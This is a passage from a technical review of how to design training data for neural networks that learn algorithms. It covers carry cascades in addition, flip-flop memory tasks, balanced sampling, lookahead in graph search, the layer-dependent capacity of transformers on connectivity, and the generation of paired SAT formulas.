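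Learning more rounds at once was harder. On 64-node graphs, a three-layer network trained on three rounds scored 0.0075 on the mixed set and 0.0155 on Erdős–Rényi graphs. Applying the two-round network twice, to compute four rounds, gave better scores of 0.0040 and 0.0051. A two-layer network could not learn three rounds, because information moves only one edge per layer, and it scored 1.54 on the mixed graphs. For longer computations, these few results favour learning a small number of rounds well and repeating them, but four rounds are too few to show how quickly errors accumulate on a long path.

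Wittig and colleagues also describe a training set that mixes random graphs with the minimal paths, but they give no score for it in their tables. Their experiments therefore don't provide the missing comparison with random graphs either.

### Exact learning from instructions

For some other tasks, researchers have proved that training itself leads to exact answers. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) studies two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where the neural tangent kernel describes how gradient descent changes the network's outputs. The researchers can therefore prove what trained networks will predict, whereas the Bellman–Ford theorems apply only to networks that already have a low loss.

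They prove that a large enough ensemble of such networks can, with high probability, learn four tasks exactly. The tasks are rearranging bits, adding binary numbers, multiplying them, and executing the instruction "subtract and branch if negative", which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different point in the program if the result is negative. Any computer program can be built from this instruction, so the result extends in principle to everything a computer can calculate.

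Back de Luca and colleagues use training data that isolate the rules for individual bits, so the number of examples they need grows only logarithmically with the number of possible inputs. Column addition illustrates the saving. Each column depends only on two bits and the incoming carry, which makes eight cases. For two 20-bit numbers, covering all eight cases in each of the 20 columns takes 160 examples, while there are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs of numbers. Each additional digit adds only eight examples but quadruples the number of pairs. They also control how strongly the training examples influence one another's predictions, so that the bit-level rules don't interfere.

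*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* extends the approach to message-passing networks. It trains the small network inside each node on binary instructions for a graph algorithm's local updates. The number of instructions either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the size of the largest graph the network must handle.

These proofs require more from the designer than the path graphs do. The three paths for Bellman–Ford contain only inputs and final distances, and the network has to learn a procedure that connects them. In the exact-learning results, the designer breaks the algorithm into elementary rules and writes them into the training set. Edge cases that these rules cover need no separate treatment. A long carry, for example, is the same one-column rule applied many times. But the approach works only when the designer already knows the full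 algorithm, and the proofs apply to infinitely wide networks, so they don't establish how wide a real network would have to be.

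## Making rare cases common in arithmetic and sequence tasks

A designer doesn't have to write an algorithm's rules into the training set. A simpler method is reweighting, which keeps the ordinary random generator but raises the share of instances in which a difficult event occurs. A share $\lambda$ of the training instances comes from a modified generator $E$ that produces the event often, and the rest comes from the ordinary distribution $D$. The expected training loss is then

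$$(1-\lambda)\,L_D + \lambda\,L_E$$

If the event has probability $q$ under $D$ and $q_E$ under $E$, a shortcut that fails only on that event can now increase the expected loss by as much as $(1-\lambda)q + \lambda q_E$ times the largest possible loss, instead of $q$ times. This maximum increase may be hundreds of times as large as before.

### How rare a long carry is

In 55555 + 44445, the last column sums to 10 and each of the other four sums to 9. The carry from the last column turns every 9 into a 10, so the answer is 100000. Whether a column carries depends on the column to its right only when its own digits sum to 9.

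Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to exactly 9, 45 sum to 10 or more and 45 sum to 8 or less. With random digits, the probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next four is therefore

$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045$$

A million random five-digit sums contain about 45 carries that pass through four columns whose digits add to 9. In ten-digit sums, such a carry can start in any of six columns, so a million sums contain about 270. Each additional column that adds to 9 makes the carry ten times rarer. The longest chain in a ten-digit sum, a carry through nine such columns, occurs about once in 2.2 billion sums.

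### Enriching the data with carry cascades

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. The model handled 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two columns whose digits sum to 9.

The proposed explanation for the failure is that the network uses only three columns to compute a middle digit of the answer. It uses the sum of that digit's own column, whether the next column to the right carries or sums to 9, and whether the column after that carries. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on a carry that starts three columns to the right, one column beyond those the network uses. The network also writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

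Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, enriched 60% of the training data with edge cases and left the other 40% random. To make carries cascade, they changed a random subset of the digits in one of the two numbers so that those columns summed to 9. For example, 38172 + 50946 has no column that sums to 9. Changing the first two digits of the second number gives 38172 + 61946, where a carry runs through both changed columns and the answer becomes 100118.

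The subset has to leave some columns alone, because a sum in which every column adds up to 9 has no carry at all. If each column has an even chance of being changed, the probability of a carry from a given column through the next four 9s is

$$0.225 \times 0.55^4 \approx 0.021$$

A mix of these examples with 40% random sums has about 12,400 such carries per million examples instead of 45. Changing 78% of the columns would give the highest probability, about 4%. The method produces runs of 9s with no carry arriving from the right just as often. Without them, a network could learn that a run of 9s always means a carry.

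The networks' errors per million test questions were as follows.

| Network | Digits | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition only, one layer | 5 | 12,621 | – |
| Addition only, two layers | 5–13 | 0–3 | – |
| Addition only, two layers | 14 | 199 | – |
| Addition only, two layers | 15 | 10 | – |
| Subtraction only, two layers | 5–12 | – | 1–6,672 |
| Both operations, three layers | 5–12 | 0–2 | 0–295 |
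| Both operations, three layers | 13 | 399 | 4,164 |

The networks for both operations in this table started from random weights. Quirke and colleagues also trained others that started from the weights of an addition network.

The one-layer network's error rate was 1.26%. About 1.35% of random five-digit sums contain a carry that passes through at least two columns whose digits add to 9, so the network probably failed on nearly all of these sums and almost no others. The two five-digit networks with two layers each answered a million questions without error. If those questions were random, each set included about 13,500 of these sums.

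This improvement followed two changes, adding a layer and enriching the data. How much enrichment helped the two-layer networks is unknown, because Quirke and colleagues don't report one trained on random data alone and their statements about enrichment conflict. In one appendix they write that it lowered the loss, but in another they list more frequent cascades among the changes that sped up training without lowering the loss. Adding attention heads, the components that move information between positions, didn't help a one-layer network either. The smallest network that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads each. Most likely, the one-layer network could not represent long cascades, however often they appeared in its training data.

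The accurate networks seem to have learned a general method for cascades. Quirke and colleagues found that these networks sort each column into one of three classes: certain to carry, certain not to carry, or uncertain because it sums to 9. An uncertain column carries only if the column to its right carries. In 555 + 448, the classes from left to right are uncertain, uncertain and certain to carry, so all three columns carry.

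A million random questions are a weak test of long cascades in longer numbers, because for 13-digit sums they would include only about three in which a carry passes through six or more columns that sum to 9. However, Quirke and colleagues give individual examples that their networks solve, such as 555555555 + 444444448, where the carry passes through eight such columns.

Subtraction needed different enrichment. Early networks answered −000000 instead of +000000 when both numbers were the same, so the researchers raised the frequency of identical six-digit pairs from 0.0001% to 0.6%. The networks were also worse at negative answers, even though nearly half of random subtractions have one. The researchers made these answers more frequent by adding 1 to every digit below 9 in the second number.

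Results for subtraction-only networks depended heavily on the random starting point. Two six-digit networks trained for the same number of steps made 2 and 3,889 errors per million. A borrow passes through columns whose two digits are equal, just as a carry passes through columns that sum to 9. The listed changes produce long runs of such equal-digit columns only when the two numbers are identical, which may be one reason for the weaker results. It can't be the only reason, because the networks trained on both operations usually did much better at subtraction.

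### Longer numbers are a different test

Training a network on more five-digit sums with carry cascades gives it more examples of rare cases, but only at a length it already sees. The network still gets no examples of six-digit sums, and it can fail on those even when they involve no carries.

Priming adds a few long examples to the training set to help a network handle longer inputs. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for multiplication. The paper's transformers could add 15-digit numbers after training on 5-digit ones if they represented positions relative to one another, but relative positions did not work for multiplication. With 10 to 50 long examples in the training set, networks trained on products of 5-digit and 3-digit numbers could multiply 35-digit numbers by 3-digit ones. The number of long examples needed grows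 with the logarithm of the training set's size, so each tenfold increase in the ordinary data requires the same number of additional long examples.

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a similar effect in addition. Networks trained on three-digit sums got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training set, less than 0.1% of the examples, brought accuracy close to 100%. Kruthoff suspects that so few examples are enough because the network has already developed the parts for adding and carrying, and can reuse them at the new positions.

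These results show that networks can learn to handle longer numbers from very little data, but they don't measure extrapolation to a length absent from training. They also provide little evidence about cascades, because a hundred random six-digit sums contain only about two in which a carry passes through two or more 9s. A network could fail on every such sum and still get about 98% of random six-digit sums right.

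Very long carries involve both kinds of difficulty. The Neural GPU, for example, failed on 30-step carries after training on 20-digit numbers. Making long carries more common in the 20-digit training examples would not have added any 30-step carries, because a carry chain cannot be longer than the numbers being added.

### Flip-flop sequences

A flip-flop is a memory that holds a single bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used one to compare added data with changes to the network and its training. Their sequences have 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must return the bit from the most recent write. For example, a read after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0" should return 0.

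In the standard training data, 10% of instructions are writes, 10% are reads and 80% are ignores, apart from a fixed write at the start and a fixed read at the end. A read therefore usually follows its write closely. The probability that none of the previous 100 instructions is a write is

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$$

or about one in 38,000. Liu and colleagues made this case common in a sparse test set, where 98% of instructions are ignores and 1% are writes. There, the same probability is 37%. They also used a dense test set with only 10% ignores, in which many recent writes compete with the last one.

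Their standard transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. It normally made no errors on test sequences like those in training, but made occasional errors on both the sparse and dense sets. The number of errors varied widely between training runs, so they trained at least 25 copies for each change they tried.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| More ordinary data, longer training or a larger network | Some improvement, but sometimes better on one test set and worse on the other |
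| Randomly blanking half of the input representation during training | Among the largest reductions on sparse sequences from changes to training |
| Penalising attention spread over many positions | About ten times fewer errors, mainly on sparse sequences |
| Fixed instead of learned codes for positions | The most helpful of the design changes on dense sequences |
| Training on a mixture with 10%, 90% and 98% ignores | By far the largest reduction for a transformer, with no errors in 6 of 25 runs |
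| Using an LSTM instead of a transformer | No errors in any of 100 runs |

The mixture's improvement was orders of magnitude larger than the gain from additional ordinary data, longer training or a larger network. But 19 of the 25 runs still made at least one error. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on rarer data works perfectly, a stronger claim than this result supports.

They also measured errors on the same three distributions that made up the training mixture, so the result shows that a transformer can learn these cases when they are common in its training data, but not that it would handle sequences with 99.5% ignores. They trained more than 10,000 transformers with a wide range of settings and found no reliable alternative to adding the data.

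The LSTM, an older kind of network, reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a stored state. It had only 133,000 parameters and trained on a twentieth as many sequences, with no rare ones added. Its stored state suits this task much as min aggregation suits Bellman–Ford. A designer who can choose such an architecture may not need reweighting. But that choice has other consequences, and the flip-flop experiments cover only a one-bit memory.

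### Addition tests without enrichment

More recent experiments show how many errors remain in small transformers trained only on random sums. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks with about 10 million parameters to add two, three or four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. They selected models that got more than 97% of ordinary test sums right, then tested them on three kinds of unusual sum.

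In the hard-carry test, every column has the largest possible carry, as in 999 + 999. In the second test, all the numbers have the same first two digits, as in 314 + 316 + 311 + 319. In the third, the answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. The training set is a million sums drawn uniformly at random, so we can calculate how often each kind should occur in it.

| Test | Numbers added | Expected per million random sums | Accuracy |
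|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 2 | 131,000 | 99.99% |
| Hard carry | 3 | 5,700 | 99.48% |
| Hard carry | 4 | 107 | 95.17% |
| Same first two digits | 2 | 9,000 | 99.98% |
| Same first two digits | 3 | 90 | 99.15% |
| Same first two digits | 4 | 1 | 97.07% |
| Near a multiple of 1,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 98.03% |
| Near a multiple of 1,000 | 3 | 5,000 | 97.22% |
| Near a multiple of 1,000 | 4 | 5,000 | 95.25% |

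About 13% of random two-number sums meet the hard-carry test's condition, so these cases aren't rare. Four-number sums that meet it are rare, and accuracy on them is lower. But rarity alone doesn't explain the results. Only about one in a million random sums has four numbers with the same first two digits, yet the network got 97% of these right, and they don't need unusual carries.

In two-number addition, sums near a multiple of 1,000 produced by far the most errors. For example, every column in 890 + 109 = 999 sums to 9, so nothing carries. Adding one more gives 891 + 109 = 1,000, where a carry from the last column changes every digit of the answer. Of the 999 ordered pairs that sum to 1,000, 900 involve a carry through two columns that each sum to 9. Quirke and Barez also found these cascades difficult, although the failure rate here was only about 2%.

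The drop for four numbers may partly reflect a general difficulty with longer sums. Zhao and colleagues report only that ordinary accuracy was above 97%, so the gap between ordinary and hard-carry sums could be as small as two percentage points. By default, their networks also chose each digit with some randomness, which can add errors unrelated to carries. The study has no enriched training set for comparison, so its results show how far random data falls short but not how much reweighting would help. Cascades in three-digit sums are also short and fairly common. A carry through two 9s occurs about 4,500 times in a million random sums of two numbers, which is probably enough for a network of this size to learn from.

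### Balanced sampling

A designer can divide the instances into groups by difficulty and draw equally from each, instead of adding one rare case. Zhao and colleagues did this for comparing two four-digit numbers. Under uniform sampling, only one pair in 900 has the same first three digits, and one in 9,000 is identical, so a training set of 45,000 pairs, the size they used, would contain about five identical pairs. Their balanced set has five equal groups, in which the first zero, one, two, three or four digits are guaranteed to match. The last group alone contains about 9,000 identical pairs.

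A sorting experiment showed why uniform sampling was a problem. A network trained to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999 reached perfect accuracy on similar lists. But when the numbers differed only in their fourth digit, its accuracy at ordering those digits stayed at about 70%. On lists with one number of each length from one to four digits, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920, its accuracy was below 10%. A set of 100,000 uniform lists contains only about two lists of that kind.

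In the set used for the main sorting experiments, each number was equally likely to have three or four digits, and the number of leading digits the numbers shared was balanced. The set contains no one- or two-digit numbers, so it leaves out some of the lists on which the uniform network failed. It made length and closeness easier to learn partly by narrowing the task.

Even with this balanced set, unusual combinations remained difficult. The final error rate on ordinary test lists was 1.7%. When two numbers' second and fourth digits implied opposite orders, the network returned numbers assembled from parts of different inputs 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the digits implied the same order. The designer had balanced length and closeness separately but had not balanced this conflict between digits.

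### What reweighting costs

A designer has to identify a difficult case before making it common. Quirke and colleagues added more training examples of the cases that their early networks got wrong. This works for errors that testing reveals, but nobody is likely to look for the answer "−000000" in advance. It can occur when a number is subtracted from itself, which random tests of six-digit subtraction would include only once in a million questions.

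Enrichment may also change accuracy on ordinary inputs, because networks have limited capacity and training ends before every error disappears. If 60% of a fixed number of examples are enriched, only 40% are ordinary. In principle accuracy doesn't have to change, since the right answer to a problem is the same however often the problem appears, and a network that answers everything correctly has the lowest loss under any mixture. Neither the addition nor the flip-flop experiments compare ordinary accuracy with and without enrichment for otherwise identical networks, and 60% may be far more than necessary.

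Some evidence suggests that one kind of instance can slow learning of another. When all numbers in the sorting task of Zhao and colleagues had four digits, a network took 130 training steps to order the first digits with 80% accuracy. When the data also included three-digit numbers, it took 310. In Kruthoff's experiments, a network trained on three-digit sums and then on 500 six-digit sums reached 94% accuracy on six-digit sums but had 97% accuracy on three-digit sums, where the standard two-layer networks had reached perfect accuracy.

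Reweighting can even create a new shortcut. In the comparison task, only 11% of uniformly sampled pairs that share their last three digits are equal, because the first digits usually differ. In the balanced set, 99.9% of such pairs are equal, because nearly all of them come from the groups with matching first digits. A network could therefore learn to answer "equal" after checking only the last three digits and almost never be wrong in training.

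Zhao and colleagues observed an error of this kind on pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the first digit. The network first learned to compare these pairs correctly, then got worse at about step 200, when it was learning to recognise equal numbers. It recovered later in training. A designer can avoid this shortcut by adding such pairs to the training set.

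## Choosing how hard the training graphs should be

Reweighting makes difficult cases more common, but the designer still has to decide how difficult they should be. Two groups that trained transformers on graph problems seem to give opposite advice. One got better results by making its training graphs much harder than random ones, and the other by removing the hardest random graphs.

### How far ahead a search has to look

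In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find the next node on a path from a start node to a goal. The input names both nodes and lists the edges of a directed graph with no cycles. An answer is correct if it is the next node on any path to the goal.

They measure the difficulty of an instance by its lookahead, the number of steps a search must cover before the right choice is clear:

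$$\text{lookahead} = \min\left(|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\right)$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of edges on the path $P$ from the start to the goal. The $S_i$ are the other paths out of the start that share no node with $P$ after the start.

Suppose the right path is S → A → B → G and the only other edge out of S leads to a dead end, C. The lookahead is 1, because one step is enough to rule out C. If the wrong branch continues from C through D to E, the lookahead is 3.

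Random graphs rarely need much lookahead. The researchers' simplest generator places the nodes in a row and gives each one between one and four incoming edges from earlier nodes, usually one. They kept this number low because dense graphs have even shorter paths. Most of the graphs still had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger values were exponentially rarer. With 41 nodes, values above 6 almost never occurred.

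A simple calculation shows why. If every node had exactly one incoming edge, the average distance from the first node to the last would be

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{40} \approx 4.3$$

Extra incoming edges can shorten the shortest route but never lengthen it. A large lookahead also requires a wrong branch about as long as the right path, which makes it even rarer.

### Making every lookahead equally common

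Saparov and colleagues therefore wrote a second generator, which builds a graph around a chosen lookahead $L$:

1. Make a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal.
2. Attach one or more wrong branches to the start, each with $L$ or $L+1$ edges.
3. Add a chain that leads into the start.
4. Add more nodes, each with up to three edges in and three edges out, and favour connections to nodes that already have many.
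5. Renumber all the nodes at random.

The wrong branches make an $L$-step search necessary. Without steps 3 and 4, the start would always be the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node would have exactly one, so a network could use these regularities as shortcuts. Random renumbering stops the node numbers from revealing the path.

A graph with 41 nodes can have a lookahead of at most 20, because the start node and two chains of 20 edges use all 41 nodes. No nodes are left for steps 3 and 4, so the hardest graphs are also the least varied.

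The researchers drew $L$ uniformly, the same kind of reweighting that others used in arithmetic, and called the result the balanced distribution. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples from each distribution, or about 44 million per lookahead for the full balanced distribution. They also tried star-shaped graphs, in which separate chains lead out from the start.

| Training graphs | Accuracy on new graphs |
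|---|---|
| Random | Low at larger lookaheads, even at 5, which occurred in training |
| Star-shaped | Reasonable on balanced graphs, lower on random ones |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Good up to 14, but not beyond |

The star-shaped graphs probably transferred less well because none of their nodes has more than one incoming edge.

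Only the last row tests extrapolation to longer lookaheads, and the gain is just two steps. The same six-layer transformer handled lookaheads up to 20 when its training data contained them, so the architecture did not cause this limit.

Saparov and colleagues traced the computations inside the trained networks and found a likely explanation. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that can reach it, or that it can reach, and each layer merges some of these sets. In the first two layers of the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, nodes on the path mostly copied from the node one step earlier. In the third layer they mostly copied from two steps earlier, and in the fourth from four steps earlier, so their reach after each layer was 1, 2, 4 and then 8 steps. If the doubling continued, the reach would be 32 steps after six layers.

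However, the networks didn't always merge the largest sets available. They had enough layers to solve the training graphs, whose lookaheads were at most 12, without doing so. The researchers attribute the failure on lookaheads beyond 14 to this.

### Larger graphs were harder to learn

Saparov and colleagues also trained eight-layer transformers on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starts for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy within 236 million examples fell towards zero. Larger transformers did not consistently do better on graphs of up to 31 nodes.

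Limited reach is an unlikely cause, because eight layers could reach 128 steps if the reach doubled with each layer. The right weights probably exist, but training rarely finds them. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of graph size, though, because larger balanced graphs also allow longer lookaheads.

The number of nodes alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers on labelled pairs of nodes from a single fixed graph to infer which nodes are connected. The graph itself was not part of the input. With ten separate chains, results improved as the graph grew from 50 to 800 nodes in total, but the task became harder when they divided the same number of nodes into more chains.

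### A transformer that failed on easy graphs

Ye and colleagues studied a related task in which the network receives a whole graph and must decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them. They trained a two-layer transformer on a billion 20-node Erdős–Rényi graphs with an edge probability of 0.08. Each node has about 1.5 neighbours on average, so the graphs usually consist of several separate pieces.

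This is the transformer from the first section that did almost perfectly on random graphs but failed on two separate ten-node chains. It also scored close to zero on two separate ten-node cliques, in which every node shares an edge with every other. A graph counted as correct only if all 190 pairs of nodes were right.

In cliques, all connected nodes are direct neighbours, so the network didn't need to search any distance. Since it still failed, it must have used something other than paths.

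### Why the capacity is $3^L$

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the stored information instead of adding it to that information. They proved that with $L$ layers and suitable weights, this network answers correctly for every graph whose diameter is at most $3^L$. One layer can therefore handle diameters up to 3, two layers up to 9, and three layers up to 27.

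Each node starts with a list of itself and its neighbours. In each layer, two nodes whose lists overlap can copy from each other. On the path 0–1–2–3, node 0 starts with {0, 1} and node 2 with {1, 2, 3}. Both lists contain node 1, so node 0 can copy node 3 from node 2's list, even though node 3 is three edges away.

In general, if the lists cover $m$ steps, two lists can overlap when their nodes are up to $2m$ apart, and the copied list extends another $m$ steps. If $A$ is the matrix of edges, with each node also linked to itself, the layer computes

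$$A^m \cdot A^m \cdot A^m = A^{3m}$$

An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when two nodes are at most $k$ edges apart.

Ye and colleagues also proved that no network of this kind with non-negative weights can do better. If nodes copy only when their lists overlap, the reach at most triples in each layer, so the network misses some pair of nodes at distance $3^L + 1$. If nodes also copy without an overlap, the network wrongly connects two separate pieces of some graph. Placing those pieces beside a path of $3^L + 1$ edges gives a graph of that diameter on which the network fails.

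The proof for this second construction only covers graphs with at least $\tfrac73 \cdot 3^L + 2$ nodes, which is 23 for two layers and 65 for three.

In experiments, two-layer networks trained on 24-node graphs were correct on at least 99% of pairs up to distance 9, and three-layer networks trained on 64-node graphs did so up to distance 27. Both became unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. The two ten-node chains each have a diameter of 9, so the transformer that failed on them had enough layers to solve them.

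### An algorithmic part and a degree-counting part

Node numbers are arbitrary, so a network should treat all nodes alike. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer of the simplified network does this, the weights split into two parts. One compares nodes by the entries their lists share, which is the algorithm described above. The other multiplies the lengths of the two lists, regardless of their entries. In the first layer, a list's length is the node's degree (its number of neighbours) plus one.

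In the two-clique example, every list has ten entries. Two nodes in the same clique share all ten, and two nodes in different cliques share none. But the degree-counting part gives $10 \times 10 = 100$ in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish connected pairs from unconnected ones. It is a useful shortcut on random graphs because nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to the same large piece.

Training strengthens or weakens this shortcut depending on the graphs. Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the predicted probability that nodes $i$ and $j$ are connected, and let $D_{ij}$ be how fast the network's score for that pair rises when the degree-counting weights grow. The effect of this growth on the loss is proportional to the average of

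$$\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected pairs}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij}$$

If the result is positive, gradient descent shrinks the shortcut. If it is negative, the shortcut grows.

Capacity matters because of the fraction in the second sum. The algorithmic part can learn any connected pair within capacity, and once $\phi_{ij}$ reaches 0.99, the fraction is about 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect. The algorithmic part can't help with a connected pair beyond capacity, so the model can reduce that pair's loss only by strengthening the shortcut. If the pair's $\phi_{ij}$ is 0.01, the fraction is 99, so it can offset 99 unconnected pairs with the same $D_{ij}$.

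The training set must include graphs with separate pieces, because the shortcut gives wrong answers only for unconnected pairs of nodes. Training only on easy graphs that are each in one piece would never penalise a network for answering "connected" every time.

The formula also suggests why a few graphs beyond capacity may be harmless. Suppose the shortcut affects all unconnected and beyond-capacity pairs equally. The two sums then balance when $\phi$ equals the fraction of these pairs that are beyond capacity. If that fraction is 1%, the network gives all these pairs a 1% probability of being connected and treats them as unconnected. Ye and colleagues mixed a small share of beyond-capacity graphs into the training data of a one-layer network, and it still made perfect predictions on two separate chains.

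### Removing the graphs beyond capacity

Ye and colleagues then retrained the ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. It now generalised to two chains of ten nodes and did better on cliques. In a one-layer network, whose capacity is 3, limiting the training graphs to a diameter of at most 3 raised the algorithmic part's share of the squared weights to nearly 100%.

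The improvement in the two-layer transformer is surprisingly large, given that few graphs in the original training set exceeded its capacity. At most 18% of the original graphs had a diameter above 9, and fewer than one pair of nodes in 750 was that far apart, based on a count of the possible shortest paths of ten or more edges. Such a small share should leave the shortcut weak, according to the balance calculation above.

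Dense graphs can amplify a weak shortcut. The product of list lengths is 100 for two nodes in cliques but about 6 for two average nodes in the training graphs. That may explain the failure on cliques, but not on chains, where the product is at most 9. The experiment supports removing graphs beyond the model's capacity more clearly than it supports this explanation of why removing them helps.

### When the training graphs are too easy

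Training graphs within a network's capacity can still be too easy. Ye and colleagues got the best overall results from their one-layer network when they limited the diameter to 3, equal to its capacity. With a limit of 2, the network learned chains of length 2 but failed on chains of length 3. With a limit of 4, it struggled on both lengths.

This may also explain why adding layers didn't help in the original experiment. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, while a 20-node graph has a diameter of at most 19. All the training graphs were within the network's capacity, but few required distances close to it.

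Very easy graphs can also leave out an operation that the network needs to learn. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a transformer that explores trees by moving from node to node. When all training trees had only one level below the root, the network didn't reliably learn to move back up from a node whose children it had already explored, because only the root had any children. It did learn this step from trees with two levels.

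### Does capacity reconcile the two results?

Differences in capacity explain most of the apparent conflict. The six-layer search network could handle a lookahead of 20, but random graphs rarely needed more than 2, so harder graphs gave it more practice on problems within its capacity. The two-layer connectivity network could handle a diameter of 9, and some of its random graphs exceeded that. In both cases, the best training set covered difficulties up to a level the network could still handle.

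The match is incomplete because neither group tested the other's condition. Saparov and colleagues did not train a shallow network on lookaheads beyond its reach, a test that would show whether such graphs also strengthen a shortcut in search. Capacity doesn't explain why their eight-layer networks failed to learn larger graphs, so a designer has to consider what the network can learn in training as well as what it can represent.

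The formula $3^L$ doesn't apply to other tasks. For search on a list of edges, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, for $k \ge 3$. With six layers, that is only 9 steps, less than half of what the six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues learned. The construction doesn't rule out 20 steps, because it only proves that 9 are possible.

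A network's capacity also changes if it can output intermediate steps. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough for a complete depth-first search when the network outputs one move at a time, including moves back from dead ends. In experiments by Saparov and colleagues, three-layer networks also learned to search this way, but they still had more difficulty as the graphs grew.

### Limits of the theory

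The proof that $3^L$ is the maximum applies to the simplified transformer with non-negative weights. A network with negative weights can subtract one piece of information from another, and the proof doesn't show that such a network has the same limit. Ye and colleagues didn't constrain the weights in their experiments and still found the predicted limits, but they tested only models with two and three layers.

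The results about training need stronger assumptions. They cover Erdős–Rényi graphs and networks that already treat all nodes alike in every layer. They also assume that the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones, and the theorem doesn't show that this follows from the share of graphs within capacity. Under these conditions, training removes the shortcut completely. For any other training set, a designer has to test whether it does.

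### Estimating capacity and setting the range

A designer can measure capacity as Ye and colleagues did, by plotting accuracy against the distance between nodes. The designer should train several copies of the network, each from a different random start, on graphs with distances well beyond the suspected limit. The capacity estimate is the greatest distance at which the best copy still gets, say, 99% of connected pairs right.

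The training graphs have to extend past the network's capacity limit, because otherwise a drop in accuracy could come from the training data instead. The search network trained on lookaheads up to 12 would have appeared to have a capacity of 14, although the same architecture could handle 20. The test must also include unconnected pairs, since a network that always answers "connected" gets every connected pair right at any distance.

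For connectivity, the theory predicts the following values.

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 9 | 27 |
| Diameters to try when measuring it | 1–14 | 1–40 |
| Diameters in the final training set | 1–9 | 1–27 |
| Nodes in a path with the largest diameter | 10 | 28 |
| Nodes in two such paths | 20 | 56 |

If the measured capacity is lower than the prediction, the designer should use the measured value. If the task needs greater distances, the network needs more layers.

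Filtering random graphs removes those beyond capacity but leaves few at the top of the range, so it may be better to build graphs at the top of the range directly. To get a diameter of $d$, the designer can make a path of $d$ edges and attach each extra node to any inner node of the path, so that no two nodes are more than $d$ edges apart. For three layers and 64 nodes, a path of 28 nodes with four extra nodes gives a piece of 32 nodes with a diameter of 27.

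A second, separate copy of the piece completes the graph. Each node has the same degree as its counterpart in the other copy, so degrees alone can't reveal which pairs of nodes are connected. The training set should also contain connected graphs and graphs with unequal pieces, or a network could learn that every graph splits into two halves. Ye and colleagues filtered random graphs instead of building them, so their results don't show how well a constructed set would work.

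With 10,000 graphs per diameter, the two-layer set has 90,000 graphs and the three-layer set has 270,000. If the capacity estimate is uncertain, the designer can add a small number of graphs one step above the estimate, since the one-layer network tolerated a small share of graphs beyond its capacity.

The same ranges would be a poor choice for next-node search. If reach doubles with each layer, as it did in the network of Saparov and colleagues, three layers cover only four steps. With lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 27, about 85% of the training graphs would need more steps than the network can cover.

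## Building instances by small changes and by adversarial search

A designer can also make new training instances by changing existing ones. Some changes reverse the right answer, so they test whether a network uses the detail that determines the answer. Others leave the algorithm's next step unchanged, so the network should compute the same step on both versions. A search program can look for changes that make the current network fail. All these methods require the designer to know the right answer to the changed instance.

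### Pairs of formulas that differ in one literal

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of literals, which are variables or their negations. A choice of values satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal.

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a message-passing network called NeuroSAT to answer this question. They point out that in some easily built data sets, crude statistics are enough to predict the answer. For example, adding a clause can only rule out solutions, so if the unsatisfiable formulas are usually longer, a network can do well by counting clauses. They generated their formulas in pairs to prevent this:

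1. Draw a random clause with a few variables (a little over four on average), and negate each with probability one half.
2. Add it to the formula, and use a conventional solver to check whether the formula still has a solution.
3. Repeat until it has none. This is the unsatisfiable formula of the pair.
4. Negate one literal in the last clause. This gives the satisfiable formula.

A small pair with three variables looks like this.

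| Clause | Unsatisfiable formula | Satisfiable formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | a or b |
| 2 | not a or b | not a or b |
| 3 | not b or c | not b or c |
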